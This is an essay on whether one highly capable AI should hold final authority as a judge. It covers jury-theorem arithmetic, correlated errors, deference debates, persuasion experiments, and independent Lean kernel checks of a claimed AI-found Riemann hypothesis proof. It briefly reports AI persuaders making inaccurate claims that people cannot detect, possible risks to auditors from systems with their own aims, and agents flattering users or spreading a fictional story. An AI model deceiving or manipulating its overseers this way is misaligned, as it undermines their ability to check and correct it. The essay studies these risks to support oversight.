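# Whether one AI system should have the final say, and what independent checks add

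## The question and the reasons for having more than one judge

AI systems now judge matters that people used to settle among themselves, from whether a scan shows cancer to whether a claim in the news is true. As their verdicts improve, the case for accepting the best available system's conclusions grows stronger. But there are older arguments, most of them about human judges, for having several judges. Both positions bear on whether there should be a *final authority*, a judge whose verdict people act on and no other person, system or institution can overturn. Should a single highly capable AI ever hold that position, on facts or on values? What do independent checks, by people or by other machines, add to its judgement?

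In a construction dispute, a builder might want payment for extra work that the owner says the contract price already covered. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the system summarises the claims, the parties comment on the summaries, and the system then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it.

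An arbitrator who *consults* the system works through the file and counts the draft as one more reason for or against paying the builder. An arbitrator who *relies* on it replaces their own reasoning with the draft's conclusion, which philosophers call *preemption*. Someone who spots a mistake can still get the award changed. The system has the *last word* only if its draft takes effect and nobody, including a court, can alter it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes consulting from relying and defends consulting. Moving from reliance to the last word requires a change in the rules as well as in attitude. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes the commentator Schmitz, who doubts that an award by "pure AI", with no human signing off, would be enforceable under the US Federal Arbitration Act.

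It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a person consulted an AI or relied on it, because a human signs the decision either way. This problem arises in European data protection law. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, the law's provision on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI's recommendation, as long as the employee is not rubber-stamping.

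Two kinds of plurality are also easy to confuse. *Epistemic pluralism* means using several methods, sources or viewpoints to form a judgement. *Institutional pluralism* means dividing the power to judge among bodies that do not control one another. A company that compares answers from five differently built models has epistemic pluralism under a single owner. If five ministries all use the same model, they have institutional pluralism, but the model's errors can affect all of them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) calls the opposite of epistemic pluralism the "Platonic" approach, in which designers assume one privileged standard of correct reasoning and treat claims as credible because approved methods or institutions certify them. The paper grants that this approach fits some contexts, and mathematical proof may be one.

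Whether the builder did the extra work is a question of fact, but whether it would be fair to charge an owner who never agreed to it in writing is at least partly a question of value. The difference matters because some arguments for having more than one judge assume that there is a correct answer to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says that logical, empirical or normative facts could make a decision correct, and that the existence and nature of normative facts are controversial. It adds that these arguments do not require moral realism, because the correct answer can be set by a standard that a society has already constructed for itself, provided that the standard does not depend on how the vote goes.

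### Four reasons for plural checks

Any judge may be wrong. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the whole value of human judgement depends on people being able to correct it, and that we should rely on it only while the means of correction stay at hand. Even the best-supported beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Mill's hardest example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, in Mill's view the wisest and most humane ruler of the age, who still authorised the persecution of Christians. Mill also addressed the objection that governments must act on fallible opinions or do nothing. He replied that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from presuming it true in order to forbid such attempts. This argument supports open challenge more than a panel, and a single AI might satisfy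 it if anyone could contest its verdicts and get them reversed.

Independent judgements add information. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority verdict of several judges can be far more reliable than the verdict of any one of them, if each is right somewhat more often than wrong. The result depends on conditions that real panels seldom fully meet.

Divided power is harder to capture. In *The Federalist 51*, James Madison (1788) argued that each department of government needs "a will of its own" and should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. If judges depended on the legislature for their pay, he wrote, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". By that test, an auditor whom an AI developer selects and pays is independent in name only. Madison allowed exceptions in appointing judges, because they need special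 qualifications, so the best method of selection may matter more than strict separation, and because permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. He also considered protecting minorities through an authority entirely independent of society, but thought this precarious because such a power might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

People subject to a decision may have a claim to a say in it. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces this idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Accurate decisions do not give people that say. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a system that classifies benefit claims correctly but whose claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on research into how people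 respond to authorities and finds that they accept even adverse decisions more readily when given reasons they can understand. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, Abiri recommends published principles, short letters of reasons and a predictable second look.

The claim to a say is the most disputed of the four. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* rejects five possible reasons why being affected by a decision should entitle someone to take part in it, including self-government, welfare and fairness. Abiri's case withstands this criticism better than Warren's, because Abiri's concerns only people under an authority's power rather than everyone its decisions affect. Research on what people accept cannot by itself settle what anyone owes them.

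A more accurate AI weakens the arguments from error and from added information, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. It does not weaken Madison's argument, and may even strengthen it, because people have more reason to try to control a judge that everyone trusts.

### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each judge is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and that the judges' successes are independent. Then the probability that a majority is right rises as the (odd) number of judges grows, and approaches certainty.

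Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and the judges err independently. All three members of a panel are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority is right 89.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 94.2% for five judges and 98.0% for nine. If the nine always err together, their unanimous vote carries no more information than one vote, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

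Both conditions matter. Judges who are right only 40% of the time do worse together than alone, since a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. The equal-ability condition bears directly on a highly capable AI. If one judge is right 95% of the time and two independent judges who are right 70% of the time are added with equal votes, the majority is right 88.9% of the time, about six points less than the first judge alone. In general, adding two equally good judges improves on the original judge only if the square of their odds of being right exceeds the original judge's odds. For a judge at 95%, whose odds are 19 to 1, each added judge must be right more than about 81% of the time.

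The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such differences in competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better. One reply is that nobody may know who the better judges are. This reply is strong in politics, where there is seldom an agreed record of right answers, and weaker where an AI's error rate has been measured on similar cases.

### What independence means

Two judges are independent if, given the true answer, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. Deciding separately does not guarantee independence. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same lying witness, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Shared causes like these produce *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that different judges make on the same items more often than they would if they were independent.

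The effect can be large. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer in three-quarters of cases, and each judge is right 95% of the time in those. In the remaining quarter the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right only 35% of the time. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, and no judge copies another.

| Judges | Independent | Same evidence, sometimes misleading | Always err together |
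|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 79.3% | 80.0% |

With shared evidence, nine judges do slightly worse than one, because a majority of nine is more likely than a single judge to follow the evidence when it is misleading. Adding more judges moves accuracy towards 75%, the share of cases in which the evidence was sound. Language models trained on overlapping text may well have this problem, and researchers have measured how far their errors coincide.

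New evidence helps more than having another judge review the same evidence. A second doctor who runs a fresh test contributes information that a second doctor reading the first result cannot, although even fresh tests can share a cause of error, such as a quirk of the patient's physiology. Discussion makes the judges less independent by giving them more sources in common, but it also usually makes each of them better informed.

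Finnur Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that there is always some reason for experts to avoid being swayed by one another's opinions. Experts are autonomous, in this sense, to the extent that other experts' acceptance of a claim does not directly influence their own. They can still consider other experts' evidence and arguments. The model is a doctor who sets the first diagnosis aside when giving a second opinion, whatever the doctor privately believes all things considered. Dellsén points out that Condorcet's theorem cannot show the value of this autonomy, because it varies the number of judges while holding their independence fixed.

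Dellsén therefore offers a separate proof, which compares a more autonomous group of experts with a more dependent one. Dependence is measured by how much more often the members all accept a claim than their individual rates of acceptance would predict. The proof assumes that each expert is as likely to accept the claim as a counterpart in the other group, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim when it is true. Under these assumptions, the claim is more probable when the more autonomous group agrees on it than when the more dependent group does.

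Jack Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but rejects the second of those conditions. To see why, suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each expert accepts it half the time. Two autonomous experts both accept it in 64% of the cases where it is true and 4% of those where it is false, so their agreement makes it 94% likely to be true. A more dependent pair both accept it more often overall, in 40% of all cases instead of 34%. If they still both accept it in 64% of the cases where it is true, all the extra agreement is on falsehoods, and their agreement makes the claim only 80% likely to be true. If they instead still both accept it in 4% of the cases where it is false, all the extra agreement is on truths, and their agreement makes the claim 95% likely to be true, slightly more than with the autonomous pair.

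Dellsén replied to Wright that the comparison applies only once both groups have agreed, so it is irrelevant that dependent groups tend to agree sooner. Wright answered that the reversal holds even then, and the example confirms this. The proof assumes that dependence makes false agreement in particular more likely, so it does not establish that autonomy makes agreement more reliable.

Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable because it helps groups reason. Experts with different skills notice different flaws, and an expert who simply defers leaves their own skills unused. Wright calls this mechanism *critical triangulation*. It implies that autonomy adds little without variety, because ten identical experts who decide separately are more like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. Ten copies of one AI model, each run without seeing the others' answers, are close to this case.

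### Four questions for every case

Anyone deciding how much authority to give an AI judge therefore has four things to find out.

1. How good is the single judge? Without an error rate for the AI and for whoever checks it, nobody can tell whether the check will raise accuracy or lower it.
2. Are the checks independent, both of the AI and of one another? The evidence they use and the training behind them matter as much as whether they decide separately.
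3. Who controls the judge? This covers the power to write its instructions and replace it, and also the power to choose and pay the people who check it.
4. What happens on disagreement? One verdict may prevail automatically, or the case may go to a further judge, a step known as *escalation*. If nobody acts on a disagreement, the second opinion changes nothing.

The answers for the construction dispute are partial. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, so there was no record to assess. The human arbitrator sees the AI's summaries and draft while working on the case, so the check is less independent than a second opinion in Dellsén's sense, although the parties can correct the summaries first. The American Arbitration Association provides the system and trains the arbitrator who reviews its work. If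 the arbitrator and the AI disagree, the arbitrator's version stands, so the AI does not have final authority as long as arbitrators do more than sign its drafts.

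## The proposal that people should defer entirely to a more reliable AI

An arbitrator who revises an AI's draft award may make it more or less accurate. If the revisions make awards less accurate on average, the parties would be better served by an arbitrator who signed every draft unread. Philosophers first developed this argument about human experts, and it remains the best case for relying on a single judge.

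### The track-record argument

*Epistemic Deference* (Hauswald 2018) sets out the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's *preemption thesis*, on which an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons, not just be weighed alongside them. Suppose a patient thinks a mole is harmless because it has not changed in years, but a dermatologist says it should come out. Zagzebski thinks it would be a mistake for the patient to weigh one against the other. The dermatologist has presumably already considered that the mole has not changed, so a patient who weighs that fact against the dermatologist's advice counts it twice.

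The main support for the thesis is the *track-record argument*, which Lange traces to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answer every time. Any compromise between its view and yours risks lowering your accuracy.

An example shows how much accuracy people can lose by overriding a more reliable AI. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a person answers them correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two disagree on 32% of questions, and the AI is right in 89% of those disagreements. A person who always adopts the AI's answer is right 95% of the time. That falls to 92.5% if they keep their own answer in a randomly chosen tenth of the disagreements, and to 82.5% if they keep it in a randomly chosen half.

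People do not choose when to override the AI at random, and an override raises accuracy if the person is more likely than the AI to be right in that particular case. But before the details of a case are considered, the AI is eight times as likely as the person to be right when they disagree. For the person to be the more likely one, they need evidence that occurs more than eight times as often in disagreements the AI gets wrong as in those it gets right. A strong feeling of confidence probably isn't enough, but discovering that the AI analysed another patient's scan easily is. The track-record argument is therefore strong against overriding on a hunch but weak against overriding for a specific reason.

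In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to machines far more capable than humans. His *principle of epistemic deference* holds that a future superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom raised the principle while discussing which values to give such a system. People who specify those values directly may make their own mistakes permanent, so he considered specifying a procedure for finding the values and leaving the superintelligence to work out the result. The principle concerns the accuracy of the system's beliefs, but people benefit from that accuracy only if the system reports its beliefs honestly.

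Lange's version, *AI preemptionism*, covers existing systems as well. It applies to a "recognised artificial epistemic authority", meaning an AI that is much better placed than the user to know about some subject, and that the user correctly recognises as such. The user should let its output replace their own reasons, but only on that subject and at that time. Lange rejects the view but grants that it has more appeal than the human version. Some narrow systems do not tire, give reproducible answers and improve much faster than a person can. Lange also suggests that they work free of social and economic pressure, which is doubtful because the companies that build them have commercial interests.

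Another argument for deference is that independent thinking can do harm. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* connects conspiracy thinking and distrust of experts with two Enlightenment ideals, that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction and that they should treat every rational person's judgement as relevant evidence. On this account, someone who "does their own research" on vaccines may be following a respected but faulty standard.

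### Objections to full deference, and the replies

An authority may lack information that the layperson has. The patient with the mole might be taking a drug that is missing from the medical record. Lange thinks AI makes this problem worse, because a system's past success encourages users to assume that it has already accounted for what they know. A defender of preemption can answer that the patient should report the drug and then defer to the revised verdict. This works if the patient realises that the drug matters and the system can use the information, which an AI that reads only the image cannot do.

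Deference can also trap people under a bad authority, an objection Lange credits to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. If people whose community has taught them to trust a corrupt leader follow the preemption thesis, they will set aside the reasons that might have exposed the leader. Defenders of the thesis usually reply that it covers only authorities who actually are more reliable, and that evidence about who is reliable differs from evidence about the question. But *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. The reply succeeds only if people can get evidence about the authority from a source the authority does not control.

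Checking a claim against independent sources may become harder with AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that is preparing a report on market sentiment and picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse. The agent reports the story as news, and other AI systems read and repeat it. A user who looks elsewhere for confirmation will find many reports that all trace back to the same fictional story.

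Failures may also go unnoticed. According to Lange, people can recognize a failing human expert by incoherence, logical errors or departures from the field's methods, while AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and give no reasoning that a user can follow. This description fits an image classifier better than a current language model, which can state its uncertainty and write out its reasoning. But Marchal and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may be a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached. They also worry that people who rely on AI agents to think for them will lose the skill to check the agents' work.

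Someone has to check the AI without deferring to it, though not every user has to do so. Airline passengers do not inspect the engines, because mechanics do. The claim that an AI is right 95% of the time depends on comparing its answers with answers reached in some other way. If everybody stopped producing those other answers, the figure would gradually come to describe only the AI's past accuracy. Universal deference would also make any right of appeal worthless, because the people bringing and hearing appeals would already have replaced their own reasons with the AI's verdict.

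The last of Lange's objections concerns opacity. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system may not know which features of the scan most influenced its conclusion, and so gives up their own reasons and receives only a conclusion. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people, so a demand for full transparency before trusting an AI may be unusually strict. Patients seldom fully understand their doctors' reasoning. This reply seems right for cases like those in which people have tested the system, but opacity does more damage when conditions change. A doctor who knows that a system relies on tissue texture can guess that a new scanner might cause errors, without having to wait for them to appear.

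Complete deference also faces political objections. *Facing AI*, a conference abstract, accepts that AI may become more reliable than human experts but warns that deference to it could harm democratic deliberation and invite misuse of political power. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* favors public argument among human intermediaries over relying mainly on AI to resist misinformation, which it says risks overconfidence in a fallible authority. Mill's case for open challenge also rests on the fallibility of authority. A better track record does not resolve these objections, because they concern who holds power over what people believe.

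### Lange's total evidence view

Lange instead proposes that users consult the AI and treat its output as a *contributory reason* alongside their own reasons. In practice, this means users would defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI with an excellent record at reading chest X-rays of adults. The doctor should not defer to it, or should reconsider deferring, if the question falls outside the subject on which the system has been validated, as it does when the patient is a child. The same applies if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as an audit finding that the system often misses pneumonia in images from one make of scanner. It also applies if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if the doctor has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an old lung operation the patient has just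 mentioned.

Lange claims three advantages for this view. It keeps experts engaged, so their skills are less likely to decline. It justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy, separately from the moral arguments about accountability and autonomy. It also explains why distrust of an AI with a poor or unknown record is reasonable, though the AI's developers might call it prejudice against new technology. Lange adds that few current systems meet the standard for deference, although some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

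The claim about skills is the weakest. A doctor who defers by default and watches for exceptions gets less practice at reading scans than one who reads each scan before seeing the AI's answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor may also stop looking carefully for the 5% of cases it gets wrong. Experiments, including trials of doctors working alongside AI, can test how well people spot exceptions.

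The view is also closer to preemption than it first appears. When none of the four conditions holds, the doctor does as the AI recommends, and a preemptionist could accept most of the exceptions as cases where the AI is not an authority. The two views differ more clearly over what to believe when a less reliable judge disagrees with the AI. Under Zagzebski's thesis, the less reliable judge should ignore their own contrary opinion. If an AI's output is only a contributory reason, that opinion should still carry some weight, which can be calculated.

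### How much a less reliable judge's dissent should count

When two weaker judges have equal votes with a strong one, the majority can be less accurate than the strong judge alone, as in the earlier example of judges at 95% and 70%. This is a good argument against equal votes, but it does not show that the weaker judges' opinions are worthless.

If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the outset, and all errors are again independent, an AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right. A person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3. Each such person who disagrees with the AI therefore multiplies the odds that it is right by 3/7. With two dissenters, the odds are 19 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%.

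| People who disagree with the AI | Probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| None consulted | 95% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 39% |

When two people both disagree with the AI, its answer is still much more likely to be right than wrong, so their disagreement is not enough to reverse it. But the chance of a mistake is then 22% rather than 5%, which may well justify a second look. Both people will disagree with the AI in 11% of cases, and those cases contain about half of its mistakes. Sending these cases to another judge raises overall accuracy if that judge gets more than 78% of them right. If the judge gets 90% right, overall accuracy would rise from 95% to a little over 96%.

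When all four people disagree with the AI, it is more likely wrong than right, so it makes sense to overrule it. If the AI and the four people have equal votes, the majority is right 90.3% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. If the AI's answer stands unless all four people disagree with it, the same five judges are right 95.4% of the time, which is slightly better than the AI alone. The gain is small because all four disagree with the AI in only about 2% of cases.

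These figures show a gap in Lange's conditions, under which an AI user should reconsider when a "comparably reliable" authority disagrees. None of the four people meets that standard alone, but together they give better grounds for doubt than one dissenter with a 90% record, whose disagreement would leave the AI 68% likely to be right. The figures also depend heavily on the four people making their errors independently. If they have all read the same misleading article and always err together, their dissent counts as one person's, and the AI is still 89% likely to be right.

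The preemption thesis is strongest when a single person disagrees with the AI without a specific reason. That person should still act on the AI's answer, as the thesis recommends. But the thesis is wrong about how confident the person should be, which is now 89% and not 95%. The difference hardly matters when choosing a film, but it could matter a great deal before an irreversible operation.

### Whether an AI can be an epistemic authority at all

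The proposal assumes that an AI can be an epistemic authority, which some philosophers deny. An epistemic authority, as usually defined, knows or understands much more than a novice and passes this on through testimony. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, they don't meet this definition, however accurate they are.

Rico Hauswald, the critic of Zagzebski's thesis, responded in 2025 by proposing to change the definition. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) quotes his proposal. Under it, users defer to a language model when they treat its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, strong enough for them to adopt the attitude the outputs suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth. Hauswald thus accepts that AIs can be authorities but rejects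 preemption, so deciding whether an AI can be an authority does not settle how far people should defer to it.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, hold that accurate prediction is not enough for expertise, which also requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems do not display. In their view, a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and this agent can be both an expert and an authority. IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, adds that on their account AI itself can hold weak authority in certain contexts.

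One of Mizrahi's two arguments against Hauswald is that language models are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that such output deserves no epistemic respect. Hauswald responded in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in 2026 with a paper whose title asks why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. This is a good question because a thermometer does not care about the truth either, yet people rightly trust it because someone has checked it against other thermometers. If a language model has a measured record of accuracy, its indifference to truth is a weak reason to ignore it.

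Mizrahi's other argument, that language models cannot take responsibility for what they assert and nobody can hold them accountable, is harder to answer. Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This may be too strong for belief, since an unattended thermometer still gives us a reason to think it is cold. It is much more persuasive for verdicts that bind other people, because a claimant who loses a case through a machine's error needs somebody who has to answer for it. The requirement allows people to rely heavily on an AI, but it counts against letting the AI's verdicts take effect when no person is responsible for them.

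In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that redefining authority helps much with the questions people need to answer. Bell suggests treating an AI as if it were a human witness for the purposes of an argument, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. This seems the most useful approach for anyone deciding whether to rely on a system, because they can ask how reliable it is and who is responsible for its mistakes without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

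### Where the track record runs out

The track-record argument depends on a record that people can compile only for questions whose answers they can eventually score, such as forecasts, diagnoses that a biopsy can confirm, and mathematical problems with checkable solutions. It is much harder to score whether a historical judgement is balanced or a policy is wise, and harder still to score answers to moral questions. A 95% success rate on scorable questions is some evidence of general ability, but it does not establish the same rate on other questions. Reliability may differ between the two because training can correct a system's mistakes where someone can identify them, so the mistakes that remain may be mainly ones that nobody can identify.

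MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are more optimistic. They expect AI to make accurate forecasts and to answer hard questions whose answers people can later verify. They think the trust this earns could extend to more controversial subjects that are harder to check. To build a long track record quickly, they suggest training a model on data in date order, so that a model that had read everything up to 2015 would make predictions about 2016 before seeing what happened. They concede that this exact method might be difficult and ineffective. Even if it worked, it would measure forecasting, and extending that trust to political or ethical advice would still be a guess.

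Without a record, people fall back on the ways they judge other sources. Magnus surveys these strategies in *On trusting chatbots* and concludes that chatbots challenge them in a new way. Experiments on persuasion suggest that one obvious strategy, asking the AI for its argument and seeing whether it is convincing, is a poor test.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a chat on a neutral subject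 did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54 before coaching, and sent each reply in under a second. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

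The total number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and just as strongly with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05).

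These experiments have limits as evidence about AI advisers. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, the participants were members of the public in paid online studies, and the conversations lasted about 14 minutes. A specialist with a week to check the claims might do far better. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The findings still count against trying to check a superior AI by listening to its case. If a persuasive system is wrong, a listener may be convinced anyway and pleased with how much they have learned. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the risk extends to people who audit AI systems, if the systems have aims of their own.

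### Whether competition will produce trustworthy advisers

MacAskill and Moorhouse also have some hope that competition will push developers to supply honest and reliable models, because they assume users prefer such models. But they warn that AI could give anyone the equivalent of an army of skilled lobbyists and marketers to promote false claims. People might then resist all arguments, including sound ones, and lose much of the benefit of good AI advice.

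The hopeful argument depends on users being able to tell which models are honest. In the persuasion experiments, people could hardly distinguish truthful partners from untruthful ones, and such customers would reward models that seem honest, whether or not they are. Marchal and colleagues point to a related danger, that a personalised agent may flatter its user and confirm the user's biases. Competition seems more likely to work where independent testers publish error rates, because customers can then compare models' records instead of relying on impressions. It would help least with questions whose answers nobody can score.

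Marchal and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, set three conditions for trusting AI agents as sources of knowledge. One is competence, for which they want agreed thresholds in each subject before the agents are widely deployed. A competent agent can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeps up as facts change. An agent that learns of a new pope, for instance, should also update its account of the Catholic Church's views. Another condition is that agents should behave as a good human inquirer would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of their knowledge and revising their beliefs.

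The remaining condition, falsifiability, is the most relevant to independent checks. An agent should be able to show on request what evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and when its conclusion would no longer hold. This matters most for systems that know more than their examiners. Marchal and colleagues accept that once agents outperform people in some field, examiners may have to judge whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent, because they can no longer mark the answers. Testability is a better standard than plausibility, since false claims persuade easily and people can often check a specific consequence of a conclusion they could never have reached themselves.

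## How an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

Testing one consequence of an AI's conclusion leaves the rest untested. In mathematics, however, a computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in enough detail. This meant that in November 2026 nobody had to simply trust an AI about the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

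On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Maier adds that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong.

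The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified that this proof was correct. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), applies four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. The criteria come from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody had tailored the criteria to this proof.

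### The statement and the code

A computer can check that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem means what mathematicians intend. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

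Alpöge used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project it comes from in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first statement of the hypothesis did not exclude the point 1, and that two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, noticed. The zeta function has no value at that point, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. That value turned out to be about −0.977, which does no harm. If it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

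Compiling the code makes Lean check every file, and any step that fails produces an error. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same *export*, a file that records the complete proof. Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors at MIT.

AI-written proofs can be too large for most people to carry out this step. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's writer to look at it. The writer's machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent the writer a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check that needs the developer's hardware is less independent than one anybody can run. Sutherland put the export of the Riemann proof online, and checking it takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory,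 which many universities have.

Code that compiles might still prove something other than the intended theorem. It could redefine a term or include the conclusion among its assumptions. A tool called Comparator guards against both. The person who wants the proof writes a "challenge" file containing only the statement, and the tool compares it with the submitted solution. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the statement and all the definitions behind it must match, and the solution may use only the axioms the challenger permits.

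Members of the Lean community wrote such a challenge for the Riemann hypothesis, importing only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies.

### How a small program can check a huge proof

The last criterion, validity, depends on the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. The rest of Lean helps people and AIs construct proofs. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that mistakes there cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

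That finished product spells out every step, and each step must follow one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel checks the steps against those rules, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works, so a longer proof takes more time and memory but no more skill. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a post on a personal blog, puts the core of one checker at just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. A person can read a program of that length closely, which nobody could do with 17 million lines of proof.

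A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, so Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several kernels written by different people. Most of the results below come from Sutherland's page as it stood on the evening of the release.

| Checker | Who wrote it | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files |
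| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them on a second attempt |
| con-leche | Claude, under Joachim Breitner's supervision | Lean | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Breitner, using AI to translate con-leche | Rust | Version supplied with Lean declined; on the Lean communities' list of accepting checkers a day later |

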